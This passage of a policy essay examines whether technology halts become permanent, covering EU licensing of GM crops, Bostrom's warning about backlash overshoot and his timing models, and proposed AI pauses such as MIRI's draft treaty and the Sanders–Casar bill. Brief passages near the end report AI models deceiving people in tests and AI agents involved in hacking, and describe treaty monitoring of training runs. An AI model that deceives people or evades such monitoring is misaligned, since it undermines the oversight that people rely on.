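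PauseAI gives the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning too much credit. Britain and many other European countries had already banned reproductive cloning, and Britain voted against the declaration. But the group is still right that separate national laws can hold back a technology without a binding treaty. This is also evidence against Barnett's fear that a long halt would need a world police state, although enforcement was weak. He Jiankui edited embryos and started pregnancies without being stopped, and the world found out because he publicized his work.

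PauseAI's and Barnett's uses of the precedent are compatible, since a ban can be both easy to keep and hard to lift. PauseAI wants a pause to last until it is safe to continue, so it would not consider a long halt a failure in itself. But both arguments depend on the bans having lasted for reasons that would also apply to AI. If the bans lasted mainly because few people wanted clones or edited babies, an AI halt would be harder to keep than PauseAI hopes and less likely to become permanent than Barnett fears.

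PauseAI partly answers this by arguing that a pause would not take away products people already use. Nobody can miss a model that does not exist yet, just as few people miss the chance to clone themselves. However, AI users have seen each new model do things the last one could not, so they have some idea of what they would lose in a halt, and the companies that expect to sell the next model would remind them.

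## Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union has never banned genetically modified (GM) crops, but its farmers grow almost none. A GM crop carries DNA that scientists have inserted, usually from another species. In most commercial varieties, the inserted DNA lets the plant survive a weedkiller or make its own insecticide. Selling GM seed in the EU requires a licence. Between 1990 and 2015 the EU licensed only three GM crops for planting, according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). By 2015 only MON810, an insect-resistant maize, was still licensed. Barnett feared that strict licensing would amount to a ban on AI because developers could not prove their systems safe. Licensing had much the same effect on GM crops in the EU, even when companies had satisfied the scientists who reviewed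 them.

### How an application gets stuck

1. The company submits its application with safety data. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, assesses the risks to health and the environment.

2. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, drafts a decision based on EFSA's opinion.

3. Officials from the member states vote on the draft in a committee. To approve or reject it they need a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population, as LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) explains. If neither side has one, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the states vote again.

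4. If the appeal committee has no opinion either, the Commission decides alone.

In most fields the Commission can drop a draft at that point. It has less freedom over GM products, because the law keeps them off the market until someone decides, and the courts do not allow an authority to keep an applicant waiting indefinitely. The Commission has also been unable to justify an EU-wide refusal of a product that EFSA considers safe. In principle, a deadlock should therefore end in approval.

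In the twelve years after the EU rewrote its rules in 2003, member states never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM product. Such deadlock is rare in other fields. In 2012, only 82 of the 1,946 votes held in all the EU's standing committees ended in "no opinion", meaning no qualified majority either way. The European Commission found that the opposing governments' objections were mostly not scientific.

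When the states deadlocked over imports, the Commission usually approved the product itself. It was much more reluctant to approve crops for planting. It licensed a GM potato in 2010, but a court annulled the licence in 2013 because of procedural mistakes, according to the campaign site GMWatch.

Maize 1507, another insect-resistant variety, shows how long an application can wait. The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to sell it for planting, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion. In 2013 Pioneer won a court ruling that the Commission had failed to act, but the court could not issue the licence itself. When governments voted in February 2014, 19 opposed the maize, 5 supported it and 4 abstained. Germany's abstention left the opponents without a qualified majority.

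The rules ultimately required the Commission to follow EFSA's advice and approve maize 1507, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*. Instead, Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president later in 2014, promised to review the rules. The states deadlocked again in 2017, with 13 against, 8 in favour and 7 abstaining, and the Commission still did not approve the maize. Approval would have made the Commission responsible for a crop that most governments did not want, while delay had very little consequence for it.

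Pioneer's experience is in one way worse than what Barnett described, since the company had met the scientific standard and still could not get a licence. Manheim's proposal to ban large AI models unless an international body approves them could face the same problem if approval required a broad majority. The body would need a rule for when its members cannot agree. The EU had such a rule, but nobody could make the Commission apply it.

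### The halt in approvals

The system had worked more smoothly at first. In 1998 the states approved MON810 by 10 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. But American GM soybeans had begun to arrive in 1996, the year Britain linked "mad cow" disease to deaths in people, and many Europeans no longer trusted official assurances about food. Critics and some newspapers called the new products "Frankenfoods", according to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026).

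Approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999, five governments declared that there should be no more approvals until the EU had updated its rules on labelling and tracing GM products, according to Peck's *Summary of the WTO Interim Report in EC-Biotech* (2006). The EU never formally adopted a moratorium and later denied that one had existed.

Unlike California's condition on nuclear waste, the five governments' condition was one the EU could meet by itself. It adopted the new labelling and tracing rules in 2003. That December, the member states still could not agree whether to allow imports of Bt-11, a GM sweet corn, a decision some saw as the first test of the new rules (Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* (2003)). The Commission itself approved the corn in May 2004, ending the halt after more than five years. The EU then granted many more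 import licences, but farmers planted hardly any GM crops.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO established the panel. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative, reports that the panel found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also found that several countries had banned EU-approved products without an adequate risk assessment.

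The EU lost the case but could keep its licensing system, because the panel objected to the delays and the national bans, not to the requirement for approval. The EU promised to comply by November 2007 and then negotiated extensions. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European trade, but a month later the two sides suspended the proceedings. USTR still lists the case as pending. In 2015 nine countries still had bans on MON810.

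### The right to opt out

A 2015 directive gave those bans a firmer legal basis. It lets a member state ban the planting of an EU-approved crop for compelling reasons other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA has already assessed. Seventeen of the 28 member states soon opted out for their whole territory, and some regions, including Scotland and Wales, also opted out.

The opt-out seems to have done little to break the deadlock, judging by the 2017 votes, even though a government that could keep a crop out of its own fields had less reason to block it everywhere. By then the companies had also lost interest. The chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto, which developed MON810, announced a year later that it would withdraw most of its pending applications to sell seed in Europe.

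Even MON810, the licensed crop, has declined. European farmers planted 148,660 hectares of it in 2013, 92% of them in Spain. That was about 1.5% of the EU's maize area. By 2017 only Spain and Portugal still grew it. Czech farmers had planted it since 2005, but the area gradually fell to zero. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes the decline to paperwork.

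### Planting in other countries

Farmers outside Europe kept planting more GM crops. The world's GM area grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the technology. In 2019 American farmers planted 71.5 million hectares, Brazilians 52.8 million and Argentines 24 million.

Brazil also had a halt, which competition helped to end. A court blocked the planting of GM soybeans in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled in seed from Argentina. By 2003 they had grown so much that the government let them sell the illegal harvest, and in 2005 Brazil passed a law that made approvals possible again.

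Europe had less reason to follow. The GM soybeans that attracted Brazilian farmers were of little use to most European farmers, who grow few soybeans. MON810 protects maize against the corn borer, a caterpillar that does serious damage only in some regions, which helps explain why Spain grew most of Europe's MON810. The halt was easier to maintain because, as with human cloning, few people badly wanted what it prevented.

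Europe could also import GM crops without growing them. Imports met more than 60% of the EU's demand for plant protein in 2013, mainly as soya for animal feed, and 90% of those imports came from countries where about 90% of soybean fields were GM. Feed without GM soya cost roughly €40 a tonne more under long-term contracts and up to €100 more on the open market. Shoppers seldom noticed the use of GM feed, because the law requires labels on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

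These imports made the halt much easier to accept. Livestock farmers would have suffered most from a complete ban, but they could still get the feed they wanted, so they had little reason to fight for the right to grow it. A country that stopped training AI models could likewise keep using foreign ones, though AI, unlike soybeans, might give rival states a military advantage.

### What the delay cost

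Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers would earn €443–929 million more a year if they could plant GM varieties of five crops wherever they were beneficial. The true figure depends on how well results from other countries apply to European farms and on what buyers would pay for GM crops. Even the top of the range is well under 1% of the value of EU farm output, so the loss was probably too small and too widely spread to force a change of policy.

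The evidence from countries that grow GM crops is mixed. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with bigger gains in developing countries. But in 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence in national data that the crops had substantially sped up the growth of American yields.

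The most serious claim about delay concerns Golden Rice, which nobody intended to grow in Europe. Scientists announced the rice in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and severe vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay. Some critics hold Europe partly responsible. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg, for instance, has argued that European influence led many African governments to regulate GM crops too strictly.

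The estimate for India assumes that farmers could have grown Golden Rice in the early 2000s and that people would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute that the rice was ready. They point out that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties more than ten years later. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005.

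Regulation and opposition later delayed the crop. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after farmers and campaigners sued. The overall delay therefore had both political and technical causes, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each contributed. The people who might have benefited had no vote in Europe and little influence on its rules.

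### A separate law for edited plants

In 2026 the EU loosened its rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). These techniques include editing a plant's own DNA at chosen places with tools such as CRISPR, and adding DNA only from plants that breeders could cross with it. In July 2018 the EU's highest court had ruled that the GM law of 2001 covered such edited plants. The law exempts plants bred by using chemicals or radiation to create random mutations, an older and much less precise method.

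The Commission concluded in 2021 that the old law did not suit edited plants, and in 2023 it proposed a new one. This time the states narrowly reached a qualified majority. The 18 countries that supported the compromise had about 66% of the EU's population (Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*), so it would have failed if one medium-sized country had withdrawn its support. Parliament adopted the law on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026)).

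The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. A Category 1 plant may have up to 20 genetic changes for each basic set of chromosomes. An edit may replace or insert at most 20 letters of DNA but may delete any number, and no more than three edits may fall within the part of a gene that codes for a protein. Breeders may also insert longer sequences from related plants, generally as long as they do not interrupt an existing gene.

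A plant counts as conventional once an authority has confirmed that it meets these criteria. The seed bag needs a label, but the food does not. Organic farmers are not allowed to use it. Category 2 covers all other NGT plants, including any that breeders designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide. These still need a risk assessment and a licence, and states can forbid their planting, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains.

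The developer of a category 1 plant therefore has something much easier to prove than before, because a laboratory can count changes in DNA, while a government can always ask for more evidence of a new crop's safety. Some critics think the number of changes is the wrong thing to measure, because a single small edit can have large effects.

The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission says the old GM rules cover edited plants until then. Breeders cannot use the new procedure until the Commission has specified what information they must submit. The Commission plans to adopt those details early in 2028, according to its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Parliament and the member states then have two months to object and can extend that period to four, so a small delay could push the first approvals past the starting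 date.

### Why the EU changed course

The EU could loosen its rules for edited plants because they were new enough to have a law of their own, so politicians did not have to admit that they had been wrong about older GM crops. The regulation keeps the older crops under the existing law and states that there is no sign their requirements need to change. MON810 would still need the same licence today. Britain's exception for mitochondrial donation likewise did not change the wider ban.

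Safety evidence helped, and the regulation cites it as a reason for treating edited plants differently. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the US National Academies also found in 2016 that existing GM foods were no riskier to eat than conventional ones, and Europe did not relax its rules for them. Edited plants also had an advantage because some edits are identical to natural mutations. No test can tell the two apart, so the old law would have been very hard to enforce.

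Competition probably mattered less than either. The regulation aims to make European farming more competitive, and 30 farming and food industry organisations backed it. But foreign farmers had been growing GM crops for thirty years without persuading Europe to do the same. England loosened its own rules on edited plants in 2023, but under a new agreement it will revoke them in October 2029 and apply the EU's, according to HGF's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). Access to a large market can lead a country with looser rules to adopt its neighbour's stricter ones.

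Some opponents still raise objections that better safety data would not resolve. The organic farming association IFOAM now worries most about patents, which it fears will give a few companies control over seeds. Friends of the Earth accuses the EU of putting the profits of biotechnology giants before farmers.

An AI halt defined by training compute might loosen in the same way if developers found another method of building capable systems and regulators could check it by measurement. The models the halt was written for could stay frozen, as the older GM crops have.

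## Nick Bostrom's warning that a backlash could overshoot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make people afraid of advanced AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that people might be unable to control a machine that was far better than them at nearly all intellectual work. By late 2023 governments were taking the idea seriously, and Bostrom had begun to worry that fear would stop anyone from ever building such a machine.

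### The 2023 interview

Bostrom described this worry in an interview with Flo Read of UnHerd, a British news and opinion website. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), Bostrom spent about the first 80% of the interview on the dangers of AI. He then said it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he believed that all paths to a really great future went through it.

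Bostrom compared public concern to "a big wrecking ball" that nobody can control precisely. He said that people move in herds, and that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything good about it. He suggested that the stigma might then be locked in, perhaps because existing AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship would protect whatever view was orthodox in five or ten years. He called the result a "permafrost", in which nobody ever develops advanced AI.

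Bostrom considered such an overshoot unlikely, though more likely than it had been six or twelve months earlier. He said public and policymaker attitudes had changed so much in a year that a few more years like it would bring something close to a permanent ban. One unusual year is weak evidence for such a trend. He also thought people should worry slightly more than they did at the time, but no more than that.

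Bostrom had another reason for not waiting too long. Synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology might also wipe out humanity. If AI comes last, people have to survive all three technologies, but if it comes first and goes well, it could protect them from the other two. He admitted this was too simple, since people also need time to prepare for AI.

Some commentators, including the Daily Beast in *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, treated the interview as a retreat, although the article noted that Bostrom still thought people were not worried enough about AI. Marc Andreessen responded only with "FFS".

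### How likely an overshoot seemed

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about controlling AI, agreed that overshooting was a real risk but called underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". He did not want AI abandoned for good, and in 2022 he had written that MIRI's leaders would consider it the worst catastrophe in history if humanity never built advanced AI. When people ask him to describe a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually includes some overreaction, such as society taking far too long to build advanced AI. He does so because he doesn't expect governments to get everything right.

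Mowshowitz put the chance that humanity would permanently give up advanced AI at more than 1%, and at less than 10% assuming that the technology is not especially hard to build and that civilisation does not destroy itself for at least a few decades. He thought it would be very difficult to make everyone pause and just as difficult to keep them paused indefinitely. He suspected that philosophers such as Bostrom were too ready to believe that a society could get stuck in one state forever.

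His estimate is compatible with Barnett's 10–50%, which covers any open-ended delay of more than ten years. The historical cases can't settle the disagreement about permanence, because even California's condition on nuclear waste is only fifty years old.

Much of the dispute between Bostrom and Bensinger is about how hard it is to stop AI. If modest public concern can produce a ban, more could easily push restrictions too far. But if rival companies and governments will resist almost any restraint, campaigners need far more public support than they have. Bensinger also thought building advanced AI soon would very probably end in disaster, so he had more reason to accept the risk of an overshoot.

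Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, objected to treating society's reaction as a single quantity that can be too high or too low. He expected people to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that achieve little and neglecting simple ones that would help more. If he is right, a halt could deprive people of useful AI without making them much safer.

### Why a brief pause might not end

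Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He compared building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it if they survive it, because medicine would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it now increases average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

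Press reports such as Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) featured the 97% figure prominently, though Exame noted that Bostrom does not recommend launching superintelligence immediately. The figure applies only to a choice between building it now and never building it.

When the model allows a delay, waiting is often worthwhile. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted on an online forum, if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and almost 14 years for an initial risk of 80%. In a more detailed model, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and wait months or a few years before releasing the system widely.

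Bostrom supports a short pause under many assumptions, provided it comes late and ends. But he warns that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent.

In a footnote he suggests two ways this could happen. One is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate costs far more weight than distant ones. Someone who has decided to go swimming may hesitate at the edge of cold water, and then hesitate again a minute later. Similarly, a government might sincerely plan to launch superintelligence in two years, but postpone the launch when the date arrives and the danger is immediate, then do the same at the next date.

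The other explanation holds even if everyone is consistent. Healthy people in early or middle adulthood can wait decades for a safer launch, while the old and the sick cannot. If the people who decide always come from the healthier group, they will always prefer to wait. By the time they are old, younger people will have replaced them and will have their own reasons for delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how much people's health could affect the best time to launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80%, the best wait is 6.3 years at ordinary death rates, but 18 years if everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. National leaders, however, are often old. The American president is 80 and China's is 73, so they would have good reason to hurry if they thought only of their own survival.

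Real examples of repeated postponement are easier to find. Congress has renewed its ban on editing embryos every year since 2015, and the European Commission kept putting off a decision on maize 1507 after its scientists had approved the crop. In both cases, though, officials delayed more to avoid a political fight than to avoid a danger.

Bostrom thought competition would probably keep governments from postponing superintelligence forever, because a rival would go ahead if one kept waiting. He was more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to decide when to proceed.

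### Three ways to pause

Competition also explains much of the difference between the kinds of pause Bostrom compares. A company that is ahead when superintelligence becomes possible could use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause is very unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger were obvious, the competitor might agree to stop as well, but the pause would become harder to maintain with each new company that reached the same point. The pause might also be too short to achieve much. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months.

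A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom saw a greater risk that it would stay in place after it stopped being useful. He thought a rule allowing superintelligence once developers met safety standards would be better in theory, but doubted that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

The risk of permanence is highest with an international ban. If every country enforces it strictly, the work cannot continue anywhere, and no government feels pressure to lift the ban for fear that a rival will get ahead. Weaker enforcement would preserve that pressure, but the work would move to secret programmes and to countries that refused to join. Bostrom preferred a more limited measure for when the United States and China are level. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

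The competition that would eventually end a halt also makes it hard to start one. An international ban might still have an advantage over a national one if it covered everyone. A single government would probably exempt its armed forces, and Bostrom feared this would push AI towards destructive uses and make a coup easier.

Bostrom also thought a moratorium would be less likely to last too long if officials introduced it for practical reasons than if a mass movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He gave no examples, but the recombinant DNA pause and Germany's nuclear phase-out fit this pattern. Molecular biologists began the pause and agreed among themselves how to end it, while Germany closed its reactors after decades of campaigning.

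Other cases fit less well. The US ban on embryo editing passed in a spending bill, without a mass movement behind it, and has lasted more than ten years. Japan has restarted reactors despite the very large protests of 2012. Public hostility probably makes a halt harder to lift, but a halt can also last because hardly anyone cares enough to remove it.

### Whose lives the paper counts

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive now. In a note at the top of the forum version, Bostrom says he had also planned to study the best timing for humanity's long-term survival, but had set that work aside and might never finish it.

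Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. The journalist Steven Levy raised the main objection when he interviewed Bostrom for Wired in May 2026. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, Levy pointed out that if AI killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards. Bostrom answered that he had always cared about that, but that this paper was about what would be best for people already living.

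How bad a long halt would be depends on whose lives count. If only living people count, a fifty-year halt is almost as bad as a permanent one, since most of them would die before it ended. If future generations count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, as Bostrom argued in 2003. A permanent halt would be a terrible loss on either view, assuming that superintelligence could bring the benefits he expects.

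Bostrom's models do not include the risk that a pause becomes permanent, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launch it now, and that a short pause would halve that risk but has a probability *p* of becoming permanent. Without the pause, people can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. With it, they can expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years if it ends and 40 if it does not. If we ignore deaths during the pause, it is worth having when 1,260 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* is greater than 1,120, so *p* must be below about 11%. If the pause cut the risk from 50% to 25%, *p* could be as high as about 35%.

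Mowshowitz's upper limit of 10% seems to favour the pause in this example. But his estimate includes futures in which nobody pauses, so the chance that an actual pause would become permanent must be higher than his overall figure.

All these results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. The results also depend on how much people value the near future over the distant future. If they discount each further year by 3% and face a 50% risk that no safety research can reduce, launching is never optimal in one of the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, so a permanent freeze would be the right policy.

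In one version of the paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls it only "plausible". In Watson's 2026 interview, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he still described the risk as considerable and still said the world would need rules that kept changing as AI did.

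### Whether the backlash has come

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash against AI in May 2023, some months before Bostrom's interview. He thought lost jobs, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence committed with AI would turn people against the technology. He expected researchers to leave a field that their friends and families considered evil. Investors would avoid AI companies as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and law firms, banks and equipment suppliers would refuse to work with them. Miller believed this could slow AI more than any formal moratorium, and would also make strict laws easier to pass. He cited the bans on human cloning, which had followed widespread public disapproval, as a precedent.

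Miller expected much the same process that Bostrom feared, but hoped to use it. He wrote in a comment under his essay that the right amount of stigma would pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. Another commenter doubted that anyone could control stigma so precisely, which was also Bostrom's worry. One of Miller's examples suggests that such a halt could eventually end. American states legalised cannabis as disapproval of the drug faded, though this took decades.

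AI companies had not become outcasts of this kind by late 2026. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. On this measure, public concern stopped rising at about the time Bostrom warned that it might continue to rise. However, the question does not mention extinction or a halt, so someone who only dislikes AI-generated pictures could give the same answer as someone who wants a worldwide ban.

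The events of 2026 may have changed opinions since then. OpenAI's agents had been involved in hacking, and in early September a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI threatened humanity's existence. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, wrote that within a few weeks such alarm had come to dominate discussion of AI. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, thought this very harmful to technological development and to young people. In November Marcel Salathé, of the Swiss university EPFL, argued in Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026) that the real danger was Europe missing the AI revolution. Jordan and Salathé share some of Bostrom's worry about too much fear, but heavy press coverage does not show that most people want a ban.

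Other people oppose AI because of its effects on their own lives, and some of them have already won halts on data centres. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and resumed applications in 2022 under stricter efficiency rules. Amsterdam imposed a halt of about a year in 2019. In 2025 some American towns and counties adopted temporary halts, often after residents complained about electricity, water or noise.

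These halts are poor evidence that people want to stop AI itself. Data centres also run websites, banking and video streaming, and a company that cannot build in one town can try another. Complaints about electricity and water are relatively easy to resolve, since a developer can pay for new power lines or install cooling that uses less water. Singapore could allow new data centres again because builders could meet its new conditions.

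Opposition over jobs is harder to resolve, because safer AI might replace just as many workers. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly so that the benefits of AI would not go only to the richest Americans. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would impose one.

People who want to protect jobs do not necessarily fear extinction. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), in the French labour magazine NVO, described the extinction story as a belief that research had refuted and that helped technology giants influence regulation. Campaigners have nevertheless tried to unite the two groups. Coda Story reported in 2025 on a petition about superintelligence that warned of lost jobs and freedoms as well as "potential human extinction".

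An alliance like this might make a halt easier to start, although its members could disagree about what to stop. A ban on new data centres would satisfy many local residents, but companies could still train larger models in the ones they already have. A limit on training would not help workers whose employers were replacing them with existing AI.

If they did agree on a single halt, it would be harder to lift because, as Barnett argued, better safety research would not satisfy people who had joined for other reasons. The overshoot Bostrom warned of could therefore happen even if the panic about extinction faded.

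## End dates and release conditions in proposals to halt AI

Bostrom favoured a late, temporary pause. Of four well-known proposals to halt AI since 2023, only the open letter of March 2023 specifies a length of time. The others either set a condition for ending the halt or set none, in which case it would end only if people later changed their minds.

### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter, whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the time writing safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not explain whether training could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished. If training had to wait for the protocols, the signatories were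 asking for an indefinite pause rather than a short one, with a release condition close to the strict proof that Barnett thought nobody could supply.

The letter named nobody to decide when the pause was over. Since it was addressed to the laboratories, each would presumably have judged for itself. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the signatories also wanted governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories failed to act. No government did, and within six months Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company.

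In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, the petition that linked lost jobs with human extinction. Its signatories, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They said the ban should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no end date for the ban and does not appoint anyone to judge whether either condition has been met.

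Scientific consensus looks distant. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Good evidence can change views quickly, as it did with recombinant DNA, but biologists had an experiment that could settle much of the argument. A government would also have to decide whose agreement counts. It might ask a national academy or wait until the most worried researchers are persuaded, which could take far longer.

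Public support is easier to measure, but people can withhold it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as fear for their jobs. Defenders of the statement can reply that a technology affecting everyone should need everyone's consent. On that view, a halt that lasted because the public kept refusing would be a success.

### A treaty against premature superintelligence

In November 2025 Bensinger's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft treaty, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two co-authors, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10<sup>22</sup>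 FLOP and keep track of all but the smallest clusters of AI chips. The treaty would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

The halt is supposed to last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks. The draft describes how to stop development in far more detail than what evidence would justify resuming it. Member governments would decide when that evidence was sufficient, with technical advice, so the United States and China would probably both have to be convinced. Either could also end the halt by leaving, since the other would then have little reason to stay. A breakdown of trust could therefore end the treaty more easily than a finding that AI was safe.

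### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" other advanced AI, according to Sanders' office's 3 September 2026 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

The AI pause proposed by Casar and Sanders would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. It would cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not yet public. Afterward, companies would have to submit their plans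 before development and get approval before deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A government can meet this condition without any scientific breakthrough. Congress would have to fund the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its secretary. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it was assembled from existing agencies, whereas an AI department would need to recruit specialists whom AI companies can pay far more. "Fully staffed" is also an awkward test, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by deciding that a small staff was enough. The companies could do nothing to meet the condition themselves, which is also true of California's condition on nuclear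 waste.

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the sponsors have narrowed their definition. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", which might cover models already on sale. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits the term to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains" or can destroy or disempower humanity.

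Both versions define the banned system by what it can do, so a superintelligence would be illegal even if every expert considered it safe. Safety research could help end the ban only if it led Congress to repeal it.

The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics. According to Roll Call, these would include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests. If the department read this rule literally, it could approve few frontier models, and much of the halt would continue after the pause formally ended.

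Neither the summary nor the press release mentions an expiry date, a scheduled review or a procedure for lifting the ban on superintelligence. Congress could repeal the ban, but Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that this would take a new law. Some supporters may want a less permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

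The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Both versions went to committee in September and will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the party to take up the ban and the pause on the first day of the new Congress. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Some safety campaigners also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

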